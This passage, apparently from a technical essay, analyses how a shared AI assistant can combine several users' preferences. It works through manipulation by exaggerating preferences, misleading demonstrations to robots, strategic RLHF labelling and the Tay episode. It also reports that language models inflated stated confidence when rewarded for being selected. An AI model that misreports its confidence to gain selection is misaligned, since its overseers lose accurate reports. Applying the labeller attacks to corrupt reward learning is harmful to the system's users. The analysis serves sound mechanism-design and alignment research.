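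Players can approach an equilibrium without knowing one another's targets if they take turns responding to the others' latest reports. Li and colleagues also analyse a version in which everyone reports once, knowing only how the others' targets are likely to be distributed. In that version, a report inside the range changes by 1/w for each unit change in the player's target, where w is the player's weight in the average. Players with less influence therefore exaggerate more. If weights are equal and targets are spread evenly over the whole range, the share of possible targets that lead to a report short of the edge is a third with three players and a tenth with ten.

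These players report positions rather than utilities, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Ana. A player who exaggerates a position too much can push the average past their own target, which is why the third person in the office stops at 24. Ana can't overshoot, because once the assistant has picked her favourite plan, larger numbers change nothing. Li and colleagues also consider a variant closer to her situation, in which each player wants the average to go as far as possible in some direction. Reporting at the limit is then a best choice whatever the others do.

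A similar link between influence and exaggeration exists when an assistant adds up its users' utilities. The capture threshold rises with the number of people who lose out, so users have to exaggerate more to get their way when the assistant has many users.

Li and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop averaging. Journals average reviewers' scores and universities average students' ratings of teachers. Many know that this invites manipulation but accept it because an average uses more of the information in honest reports than a median does.

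### Exaggerating through behaviour

An assistant could ignore what users say and learn from what they do. This makes exaggeration harder work, but users can still exaggerate.

Suppose the assistant uses the Boltzmann choice model with the same rationality parameter for everyone, and Ana honestly chooses A over C nine times out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and the model treats the utility difference as proportional to the logarithm of the odds. If she deliberately chooses C only once in 730 times, the odds become 729 to 1. Since 729 is 9 cubed, the assistant infers that the difference is three times as large. If she adjusts her other choices in the same way, she gets the scale factor of 3 that secures plan A, without saying anything false.

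Fickinger and colleagues found a more calculated attack on machines that learn from demonstrations. Their robot describes each situation by a list of features and assumes that people want some weighted combination of them. It pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the weights that make the pool most probable under the Boltzmann model. At those weights, the robot's expected total of each feature equals the average total in the demonstrations, so anyone who shifts that average can change what the robot does.

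Write φ(τⱼ) for the feature totals in person j's demonstration and φ* for the totals that person i would most like the robot to produce. With N demonstrators, person i looks for the demonstration τᵢ that minimises

‖φ(τᵢ) − (N·φ* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ φ(τⱼ))‖²

The expression in the inner brackets is the demonstration that would bring the average exactly to φ*. If the person can't perform it, they perform the closest one they can.

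Suppose a household robot has 40 minutes a day and divides them by averaging its users' demonstrations. Ana wants it to spend 30 minutes in the garden and 10 in the kitchen, while Ben demonstrates 10 in the garden and 30 in the kitchen. If Ana demonstrates what she wants, the robot spends 20 minutes in each. To raise the average to 30 minutes of gardening, she would have to demonstrate 2 × 30 − 10 = 50 minutes, which is more than the 40 available. She therefore gardens for all 40 minutes, and the robot gardens for 25. If Ben had demonstrated 20 minutes of gardening, Ana's 40 would have got her the 30 she wanted. The arithmetic is the same as in the office example, where the third person multiplied a target by three and subtracted what the others had asked for.

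This robot fits a single set of preferences to everyone's behaviour and never adds up separate utilities, so the attack works without a scale factor. Ana behaves as if her preferences were more extreme than they are, rather than making them look larger than Ben's.

Finding the best misleading demonstration is feasible in practice. Fickinger and colleagues show that it is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time (the running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem). They solved it very quickly on a small simulated grid.

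An earlier experiment by Fickinger and colleagues used a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40-step demonstrations. One simulated person behaved honestly, while the other chose the best response, counting both the reward from the demonstration itself and the robot's later behaviour. The strategic person gave the three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the partner cared only about the first feature, but did better with a misleading path when the partner cared only about the third. A plausible explanation is that the first partner was already leading the robot towards something both wanted.

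The attack assumes an attacker who knows how the robot learns and what everyone else has demonstrated. Real users will rarely know this much, but they can still make a rough attempt by exaggerating how much they want something and seeing how the robot responds.

Fickinger and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a real case. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who talked to it, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the pranksters knew they could manipulate the system, and that they did so by sending both extremely racist messages and an extreme number of messages. They compare sending the extreme messages to overstating a preference so that a compromise ends up closer to what the user wants.

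The comparison is loose because the pranksters may have wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible, in which case they weren't overstating anything. But the number of messages suggests that users could also gain weight by repeating themselves. If an assistant adds up requests instead of people, a user who sends the same request three times triples their own weight.

### Why no rule gets round the problem

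A short argument shows that no rule can use intensities without rewarding exaggeration when there are only two plans and users give up nothing to gain influence.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between plans A and C, and everyone else's reports are fixed. Ana can submit a mild report or an emphatic one, both of which rank A above C. If one of them makes the assistant more likely to pick A, Ana gains by submitting it even when the other is true. A *strategyproof* rule is one under which no one can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, so it must treat the two reports alike, taking into account that Ana prefers A but not how strongly.

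If a rule responds to how strongly users say they care, then at some point a stronger report changes the assistant's choice or the probability of that choice. A user whose true intensity falls just short of that point gains by overstating it.

A majority vote between two plans is strategyproof. Here it picks C over A by two votes to one, which is right if the original table is accurate. But if Ana is in serious pain and her utilities really are three times as large, the vote still picks C, even though she would gain 12 from plan A while the others would lose 9.

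With three or more plans, strategyproofness is even more restrictive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule with no element of chance and more than two possible outcomes must always give one particular person their favourite. In 1978 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance. As Fickinger and colleagues state his result, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds. A "duple" rule has only two possible outcomes, while a "unilateral" rule lets one person alone choose from a fixed menu of outcomes or gambles.

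Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to demonstrations, which a robot turns into a decision as a voting rule does with ballots. The theorem therefore still applies when users show their preferences instead of stating them, provided they care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards.

Letting people report numerical utilities doesn't help much either. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, even when people can be indifferent between some options, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are weak random dictatorships, which are essentially random dictatorships that allow for ties. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) summarise this result in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*.

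Under a random dictatorship, the assistant draws one user's name and does whatever that user likes best. Ana gains nothing by lying, because her report has no effect unless her name is drawn, and then she gets the plan she put first. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that when every user has the same chance of being drawn, this is the only strategyproof rule that treats users equally and always picks a plan if everyone puts it first.

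For Ana, Ben and Chloe, random dictatorship gives each plan a one-in-three chance. The expected true total is about 16.3, compared with 22 for plan C. Ana and Ben each expect 5.3 and Chloe 5.7, whereas plan C would give them 6, 6 and 10, so all three would prefer C for certain to the lottery. Brandl and colleagues describe random dictatorship as efficient when nobody is indifferent between options, but they mean that no other lottery is better for everyone under all utilities consistent with their rankings. The rankings alone don't show that everyone would prefer C to the lottery. The assistant can tell once it knows that C is a good second choice for Ana and Ben, but a strategyproof rule can't act on that knowledge.

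Duple rules can do better here. Suppose the assistant draws two of the three plans at random and holds a majority vote between them. A beats B, and C beats both, so C wins two thirds of the time and A the rest. The expected total is 20.3. Nobody can gain by lying, since each possible vote is between two plans. But even if all three users liked C best, the assistant could draw A and B and would then have to carry out a plan that everyone thinks is worse than C.

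Lederer asks whether it helps to require a rule to be proof against lying only for some kinds of user. One of his rules picks a plan for certain if all the users, or all but one, put it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Under this rule, no user can gain by lying if their favourite beats their second choice by at least as much as their second choice beats their worst. Nobody in the example meets this condition, since the two gaps are 4 and 6 for Ana and Ben, and 3 and 7 for Chloe.

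Lederer proves that little improvement is possible for users who are nearly indifferent between their two favourite plans. If a strategyproof rule never picks a plan that everyone thinks is worse than another, it can't guarantee a plan a chance of being chosen much higher than the share of users who rank it first. This seriously limits a shared assistant, because compromise is most useful for users who have an acceptable second choice.

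Random allocation can also help when the aim is less strict than complete protection against lying. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) studies how best to run public programmes with scarce resources and weak oversight. When there are many participants, randomising the allocation among those of middle type strikes the best balance between matching resources to people and maximising total utility.

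### One strategic labeller

These limits also apply to how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers compare pairs of outputs. A learning algorithm estimates a reward function from their answers and trains the model to score well on it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when labellers want different things and answer strategically. The paper assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and that the aim is to maximise the labellers' average reward.

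Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. Answer a scores ½ on both features. Answer b scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on accuracy. With honest labels, a wins with a total of 1 to b's ¾, and the first labeller gets ½. If that labeller pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity, a's total falls to ½ and b wins, which gives them ¾. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie can also succeed when the objective is to maximise the worst-off labeller's reward instead of the total.

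A single labeller can do far more damage by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about. In one example that fits their construction, there are eleven labellers, and the sizes of each labeller's weights can add up to at most 1. Ten put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy and nothing on anything else. The eleventh puts the maximum weight of 1 on some quirk of style.

| | Accuracy | Quirk | Irrelevant feature | True total reward |
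|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.1 | 9.95 | 0.1 |

With honest labels, answer a wins easily. But if the eleventh labeller pretends to care only about the irrelevant feature, with the same weight of 1, answer b's recorded total becomes 9.95 and it beats answer a. That labeller gains 0.1, and the group as a whole loses nearly all the utility it would have got from answer a.

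To succeed by inflating honest preferences, the eleventh labeller would have had to reach the capture threshold of 99, because the others lose 9.9 and the labeller gains 0.1. The limit on weights rules out any inflation. The lie gets past the limit because it changes what the labeller seems to care about without changing the size of the weights. More data wouldn't help, because the argument assumes that the algorithm learns every labeller's reported preferences perfectly. However, the construction is a worst case, since it needs an output that has a great deal of some irrelevant feature and almost nothing that people want.

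Strategyproof methods can also do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with N labellers, the worst-case welfare of any such method is at most 1/N of the best possible. The proof turns elections into RLHF problems and applies the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Suppose the method always follows the first labeller, whose favourite output is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to everyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to all N labellers. The method then produces a total welfare of about 1, when nearly N was possible. For methods that use chance, the same result follows from a problem in which every labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice.

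With 100 labellers, such a method could therefore lose 99% of the achievable welfare. Typical losses may be much smaller. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, random dictatorship achieved 74% of the best total, well above the bound's worst case of one third.

### The median method

To do better than 1/N, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problems the method has to handle. They assume that the model can combine features freely within fixed limits, so that it could, for instance, be as brief as possible whatever its level of accuracy. Formally, the achievable average feature values fill a box. Their method then has four steps:

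1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average.
3. Score each possible policy (a way for the model to behave) by the lowest total that these medians would give it anywhere within the margins of error.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

A median protects against exaggeration because a labeller who is already above the median can't raise it by going higher. In the example with eleven labellers, the median weights are 0.1 for accuracy and 0 for both other features, so answer a would win despite the lie. The formal guarantee doesn't cover that example, since a choice between two fixed answers doesn't let the model combine features freely.

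This result depends largely on the box assumption, under which the model can set each feature separately between a lower and an upper limit. The model should then set a feature to its upper limit when the median weight is positive and to its lower limit when it is negative. Apart from estimation errors, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Like a vote between two plans, it is strategyproof because how much each labeller cares doesn't affect the outcome, so none of them gains by exaggerating.

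In practice the algorithm has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and an error can change the sign of a median. Labellers may therefore still gain a little by lying. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, and how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the most they can gain is of the order of √(d/M), where d is the number of features and M is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The gap between the chosen policy's average welfare and the best achievable is of the order of

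√(d/N) + N·√(d/M)

As more labellers join, the first term shrinks but the second grows. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

The first term shrinks only if the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as more labellers join. This happens when the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but they may not be. Suppose that 60 labellers out of 100 slightly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The feature can range from −1 to 1. The weights add up to 6 − 40 = −34, so total welfare is highest, at 34, when the feature is at its lower limit. But the median weight is 0.1, so the method sets the feature to its upper limit, where total welfare is −34. Adding more labellers in the same proportions doesn't bring the median any closer to the average.

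The method stops one labeller from ruining the result for ten, but it also lets 60 people with a mild preference override 40 who care ten times as much. Whether it is worth using depends on how much exaggeration the assistant would face without it.

### How much do people exaggerate?

People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more for something than they actually would, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. This suggests that claims about how much people care are unreliable when nothing depends on them. But unlike Ana, who has a reason to lie, someone answering a survey may just forget about the rest of their budget.

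Only the ratio between users' scales matters in a weighted sum, so if all users overstated how much they care by the same factor, the ranking of options would not change. For a shared assistant, the average overstatement therefore matters less than how much it varies between users.

Language models also inflate claims when rewarded for it, according to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In one experiment, models first proposed an answer and stated their confidence in it. The experimenters then froze the answers and the evidence and asked the models to report their confidence again under different reward rules. When the reward depended only on being among the most confident, reported confidence rose by 0.218 more than it did after a neutral request to report again, and 95.8% of the eligible models crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a reward for accurate confidence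 reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

The experiment tested models' claims about their confidence, not people's claims about how much they care. It still isolates the effect of the incentive well, because only the reward changed while the answers and evidence stayed the same. The second result is a reason not to judge a remedy by the average size of the exaggeration, since a claimant close to the cutoff needs to exaggerate only slightly to pass it.

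We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which several users of one language-model assistant competed by claiming urgency. One reason may be that developers still build most assistants for one person at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that standard chat formats have a single "user" role and that training usually combines people's feedback into one objective. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does test models with several users, on tasks such as resolving conflicting instructions, protecting confidential data and scheduling meetings. The difficulty in these tasks comes from authority, privacy and availability rather than from how much each user cares.

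Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, considers robots that must decide whom to help first in a public place. She proposes that a robot should follow one of a few approved priority rules, tell people which rule it is using when it makes them wait, and let them contest the outcome but not the rule. This would make it harder for a persuasive user to talk the robot into an exception, although people could also exaggerate when they contest an outcome. Ng describes how researchers might evaluate the design but doesn't report a trial.

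The closest evidence on unverified claims comes from a study of bias, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), in which 14 language models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical costs or education. Each appeal had five versions giving different causes for the same need. In one set of rent appeals, for example, the writer had lost a job after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding something better, or had been drinking and missed too many shifts. The opening and closing paragraphs stayed the same, including a warning of eviction, so the experiment didn't test claims of urgency.

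The models gave more to people whose troubles had an outside cause than to people who had caused their own. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of race and gender, and it was consistent across models. Lukk compares the pattern with human judgments about who deserves help. But the models had only the applicants' accounts of what had happened. These results suggest that someone who lost a job through drinking could have expected more money by blaming weak sales.

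## Honest users who look more intense than they are

An assistant can overestimate how much someone cares even when nobody lies. In the previous section, Ana tripled her apparent intensity by deliberately choosing plan C only once in 730 choices. Another user might be that consistent because they choose carefully, and the assistant would draw the same wrong conclusion.

### From choices to utilities

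In the Boltzmann choice model, the probability that a user picks option x over option y is

P(x over y) = e^(β·u(x)) ÷ (e^(β·u(x)) + e^(β·u(y)))

where u is the user's utility function and β, the rationality parameter, says how reliably the user picks the better option. When β is 0, every choice is a coin flip. When β is very large, the user almost never picks the worse option. For choices between two options, this is also known as the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to learn reward functions from human comparisons. It implies that

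ln(odds of picking x) = β·(u(x) − u(y))

Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the utility difference. If β doubles and every utility difference halves, each choice is as likely as before.

Suppose β is 0.25 for a typical user. Ana's utility gap between plans A and C is 4, so β times the gap is 1, and a typical user with her utilities would pick A over C 73% of the time. But Ana thinks longer than most people before she answers, and she picks A 90% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 0.25 for everyone divides the log odds of her choice, 2.2, by 0.25 and infers a gap of 8.8, which is 2.2 times the true one. That is just short of her capture threshold of 2.25, which she would pass if she picked A 91% of the time.

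At least three different people could have produced Ana's 90%:

| β | True gap between A and C | Picks A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 90% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 90% |
| 1.1 | 2 | 90% |

Her other choices don't help tell them apart. With β = 0.55 and a gap of 6 between C and B, she picks C over B 96% of the time. The assistant assumes a β of 0.25 and an inflated gap of 13.2, so it also predicts 96%.

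The same mistake takes influence away from people who choose less consistently. A user who is tired, distracted or reading in a second language will pick the worse option more often, and the assistant will conclude that they don't much mind which one they get.

### What choices leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions different kinds of data can't tell apart, even with unlimited data. If people compare behaviours according to the Boltzmann model and β is known, their comparisons determine the scale of their rewards. If people never make mistakes, their comparisons show only which behaviour is better and don't determine the scale.

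Under the Boltzmann model, people who make mistakes reveal more about the strength of their preferences than people who don't. Mistakes are more common when two options are close in value, so their frequency shows how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that people are rarely Boltzmann-rational in practice. It also depends on knowing β. If the assistant has to estimate β separately for each user from the same choices, it can't determine the scale of that user's utilities.

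Asking users about gambles doesn't solve the problem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's result implies that the answers leave the unit of utility arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity when each resolves something the other doesn't. But neither error-free comparisons nor preferences over gambles determine the unit, so combining them doesn't either.

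Skalse and colleagues regard ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. By this standard, an unknown utility scale is harmless when an assistant has one user, but not when it adds up the utilities of several.

Fickinger and colleagues prove a related result about a robot that first watches people choose among options and then settles on one. With a single perfectly consistent person, the robot soon finds the best option. With several such people, it can keep losing utility no matter how long it continues. If Ana always picks A, Ben always picks B and Chloe always picks C, the robot learns their favourites but not that C is a good compromise. If C had been worth only 1 to Ana and Ben instead of 6, plan A would have been best by 17 to 12, but the robot would have seen the same choices.

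### Intensity or reliability

Researchers who let the scale differ between people usually take it to measure how well each person chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes giving each annotator a separate rationality parameter as a common way to model differences between annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the corresponding number is an annotator's commitment to the task, from 0 for random answers to 1 for the ideal. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) estimates a similar parameter for each group of people with shared values.

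Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate both the rewards and the scales in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. Their model multiplies a reward function that everyone shares by a scale that depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or gender. If the scale could be any function of these facts, the algorithm could double it and halve the rewards without changing any prediction. Liu and colleagues avoid this by fixing part of the scale function in advance, so the unit comes from an assumption rather than the data.

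In this model, an annotator's greater consistency always reflects more expertise rather than stronger preferences. That makes sense when annotators are judging something with a right answer, such as which of two explanations is more accurate. But Ana, Ben and Chloe want different things, which a shared reward function can't represent. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) shows how restrictive the assumption is, because in a table with a row of rewards for each person, every row would have to be a multiple of the same row.

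Economists who study consumers have had a similar debate. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some of them think much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is really a difference in how randomly people choose. The paper develops a model that allows for both, but the model may still count a real difference in taste as a difference in randomness.

Some proposals deliberately give consistent people more influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time, under different framings and when the options are reordered, and giving low scorers less weight. This is reasonable if inconsistent answers mostly come from people who have no real opinion. But in a shared assistant, Ben's interests would count for less because he answers questions about them inconsistently.

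An assistant needs evidence besides a user's choices to separate the intensity of their preferences from the reliability of their choices. For example, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to gauge intensity.

### Users who never waver

If Ana picks A every time, her estimated intensity has no upper limit. The usual method, maximum likelihood, is to find the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. The probability that she picks A twenty times out of twenty keeps rising as the utility gap between A and the alternative grows, so no finite gap is the best fit.

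This can easily happen by chance when there are few comparisons. Someone with a true gap of 4 and a β of 0.25 picks A five times out of five 21% of the time, and ten times out of ten 4% of the time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that can fit a new person's reward function from very few comparisons, because it only has to learn that person's weights on a set of shared components. The method then passes people's preferences to a voting rule that uses only rankings, so the scale of the fitted rewards doesn't affect the result. The scale would affect the result if an assistant added up the fitted rewards instead.

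In practice, developers use a regulariser, a penalty on large values that keeps the estimates finite. One common type is equivalent to a prior belief that gaps follow a normal distribution around zero. If Ana picks A over C twenty times out of twenty, the width of that distribution determines her weight:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated gap | Scale factor | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
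| 3 | 6.9 | 1.7 | C |
| 5 | 9.8 | 2.5 | A |
| 10 | 14.1 | 3.5 | A |
| 30 | 21.4 | 5.3 | A |

The table assumes that the same factor applies to all of Ana's utilities and that the assistant has estimated Ben's and Chloe's correctly. A developer would normally choose the prior to improve predictions, without realising that moving from 3 to 5 changes which plan the group gets. Limiting the size of the estimates, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with labellers' weights, has a similar effect, because the estimate for someone who never wavers ends up at the limit.

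In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained models to adapt to individual users. The reward functions had vastly different scales for different users, which made it harder to train a single policy on them. The researchers replaced each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to the other options. This kept every reward between 0 and 1 and improved performance in their simulated control tasks.

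Poddar and colleagues wanted to serve each user separately, but their method would also help an assistant that adds up users' utilities. If all three users have a β of 0.25, Ana's score is 0.83 for plan A, 0.13 for B and 0.54 for C. If she never wavers, her scores become 1, 0 and 0.5. Plan C still wins, by about 1.84 to 1.72, because perfect consistency widens the range of her scores only from 0.70 to 1. However, if a user never wavers, their scores depend only on how they rank the plans. Ana's score for C would be 0.5 whether she liked it almost as much as A or barely more than B.

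### When everyone shares one reward model

Most reward models fit a single reward function to everybody's answers, with no separate scale for each user. This can lead to the opposite mistake, understating how intense some users' preferences are. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with 100 people, of whom 70 would gain 1 unit of utility from a new option and 30 would lose 10. With β = 1, the 70 pick the new option 73% of the time and the 30 almost never do. The new option therefore gets about 51% of the choices, and the reward model scores it higher, even though choosing it would lower total utility by 230.

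Aouad and colleagues show that when the data are normally distributed, the shared model learns a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick a particular option from a pair. Someone whose probability is 73% has a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for someone at 90%. They conclude that in the limit, the model gives no weight to the people with the strongest preferences, which seems overstated. In their formula, a person's weight eventually falls only about as fast as their utilities grow, so a very certain person's influence levels off instead of disappearing, somewhat as if they had a single vote.

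Their alternative, the sign estimator, finds the utilities that agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible. In a simulation based on models of real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But like the median method, it relies on preferences being spread symmetrically, and it would also pick the new option in the example with 100 people.

An assistant that fits a separate reward function to each user can represent how strongly the 30 people object, but the number it assigns to that objection again depends on β.

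### Rating scales

People use rating scales differently. When asked to rate options from 0 to 100, some users give extreme scores freely, while others stay close to the middle. Ratings can therefore misrepresent intensity, even though asking for them seems to avoid the Boltzmann model.

Suppose Ana uses the whole scale and rates plans A, B and C at 100, 0 and 60. Ben and Chloe use only the range from 30 to 70. Ben rates the plans at 30, 70 and 54, and Chloe rates them at 58, 30 and 70. All three report their utilities honestly, but Ana uses 10 points of the scale for each unit of utility while the others use 4. The totals are 188 for A, 100 for B and 184 for C, so the assistant picks A.

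Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured such differences in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. For each of 1,394 participants, he fitted a straight line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. The slope is how many points the person's rating rises for each extra unit of the model's score, and the offset is the rating they would give an answer with a score of zero.

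Adjusting for these differences made ratings easier to predict. Correcting only the offsets reduced the typical error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for correcting only the slopes. But the slopes matter more for an assistant that adds up ratings, since an offset only shifts a user's zero point.

The slopes are also ambiguous. Raj estimates that they differ between participants mainly because of differences in values, not random noise in the ratings. A steep slope could mean that someone likes extreme scores, or that they care more about what the reward model measures. Of the six demographic characteristics he examined, only gender had a statistically reliable effect on how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This is a reason to doubt that models such as Liu and colleagues' can infer an individual's scale from age or gender, although the scale in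 those models describes choices rather than ratings.

### The largest of many estimates

An assistant whose estimates are modestly wrong for a typical user can still greatly overestimate how much one user cares. Suppose 100 people care equally, but the assistant's estimate of each person's intensity is the true value multiplied by a random error. If the natural logarithm of the error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will typically be about 12 times too high (e^2.5). With a standard deviation of 2, it will be about 150 times too high (e^5).

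Errors of this size are plausible when data are scarce. If someone with a gap of 4 and a β of 0.25 makes only five comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about as large as the gap itself.

With a standard deviation of 1, the person with the largest estimate has roughly 7% of the group's total weight instead of 1%. If a plan benefits that person and harms the other 99 equally, the assistant will choose it as long as each of the others loses less than about 8% of what that person gains. Together, the others could lose 8 times that gain. With a standard deviation of 2, the person has about a quarter of the weight, and the others could together lose 33 times the gain.

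As more people join, the largest error grows, but so does the number of people who can outweigh it. With 10,000 users and a standard deviation of 1, the most overestimated user typically gets 47 times the weight they should. If a decision affects all 10,000, that user still has only about 0.3% of the total weight. The danger is greater when an assistant serves thousands of people but each decision affects only a few. That user then wins one small dispute after another, and with a scale factor of 47 would easily beat Ben and Chloe.

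### Small chances of enormous intensity

An assistant could admit that it doesn't know how intense each user is and average over the possibilities. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot with uncertain estimates of people's rewards should maximise the expected value of whatever social objective it uses. But the average can be large even if a high intensity is very unlikely. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that Ana is an ordinary user and gives a 1% chance to her caring 1,000 times as much. Her expected weight is

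0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

which is well above her capture threshold. A probability of about 1 in 800 would have been enough.

General uncertainty about Ana's intensity has a similar effect, even if the assistant doesn't suspect that she is a utility monster. If the assistant thinks the logarithm of her intensity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, her expected weight is 1.6. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 7.4. Users the assistant knows little about would therefore count for more than users it knows well.

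If the belief has a heavy enough tail, the expected weight is infinite. Suppose the probability that Ana's intensity exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. Each time x grows tenfold, this probability falls to a tenth, so intensities from 1 to 10 add about 2.3 to her expected weight, those from 10 to 100 add another 2.3, and so on without end.

A utilitarian might reply that a weight of 11 is correct if the belief behind it is correct. Among 100 users like Ana, one would care 1,000 times as much as the others. If the assistant couldn't tell which one, it would do best on average by giving each of them a weight of 11. But the weight depends almost entirely on the 1% figure, and Ana's choices can't show whether that figure should be 1% or 0.01%.

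The answer also depends on whose intensity the assistant fixes at 1. The calculation above fixed Ben's. If the assistant fixes Ana's instead, then under the same belief Ben's is 1 with a probability of 99% and 0.001 with a probability of 1%. His expected weight is then 0.99, and Ana counts for only about 1.01 times as much as he does. Both calculations describe the same uncertainty about the ratio of Ana's intensity to Ben's, so the assistant still needs a common unit before it averages.

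### Shrinkage towards the group mean

Statisticians have a standard remedy for noisy estimates of many similar quantities, which is to move each one towards the group average. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. With intensities expressed as logarithms, the formula is

adjusted estimate = ω × (individual estimate) + (1 − ω) × (group mean)

ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true intensity between people and V is the variance of the error in the individual estimate.

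Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for true intensities and 1 for the errors. Then ω = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. If the group mean is 1, an estimate of 12 becomes 12^0.2, or about 1.6. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty, Ana's expected weight would be 1.8. Both figures are below her capture threshold.

Raj applied this method to the slopes and offsets in PRISM. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the typical error by 7.0% compared with using one line for everyone, or by 8.6% with shrinkage. Separate lines with shrinkage worked better than the shared line once a person had given at least five ratings, while those without it needed about twenty. These results show how well the method predicts ratings, but not whether it compares people's utilities correctly.

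For a shared assistant, the hard part is choosing V. In Raj's method, V measures sampling error, which falls as a person provides more ratings. An assistant that used the same approach for choices would estimate the product of β and Ana's utilities more and more precisely. After thousands of choices, V would be close to 0 and ω close to 1, so the assistant would hardly shrink her estimate, even if she looked intense only because she chose carefully.

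V therefore has to include differences in β between people, but choices show only the total variance of the estimates, which is 1.25 in this example, and not how large those differences are. If true intensity accounts for 0.25 of the variance and consistency for 1, an estimate of 12 falls to 1.6. If the split is reversed, ω is 0.8 and the estimate falls only to 7.3. Ana can therefore end up on either side of her capture threshold with the same data, depending on how the designer divides the variance.

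Shrinkage also reduces estimates that are correct. Suppose plan A would relieve Ana of severe pain and she really cares 12 times as much as in the original table. The true totals are then 127 for A and 88 for C. After shrinkage, the assistant records about 23 for A and 26 for C, so it picks C and the group loses 39 points. Under this prior, the assistant expects fewer than one person in a million to care that much, so it treats a large estimate as almost certainly a mistake.

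In Raj's study, shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. It moves estimates furthest towards the average for people who have given few ratings, and Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. He recommends a separate audit of minority raters when rare but genuine extremes matter for policy. A designer could instead use a prior with a heavier tail, which would reduce very large estimates less. That would protect Ana when she is in severe pain, but it would also give more weight to users who only appear to be in severe pain.

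## Caps and common scales

Shrinkage works only as well as the designer's guess about how much people's true intensities differ. An assistant can do without that guess if it gives every user roughly the same influence, whatever they report and however consistently they choose. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | What the assistant adds up for each user |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | u, but c if u is above c, and 0 if u is below 0 |
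| Parameter bound | θ·φ, where the length of θ is at most B |
| Range normalisation | (u − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) |
| Fixed total | (u − minimum) ÷ (sum of u − minimum over all options) |
| Equal variance | (u − mean) ÷ standard deviation |

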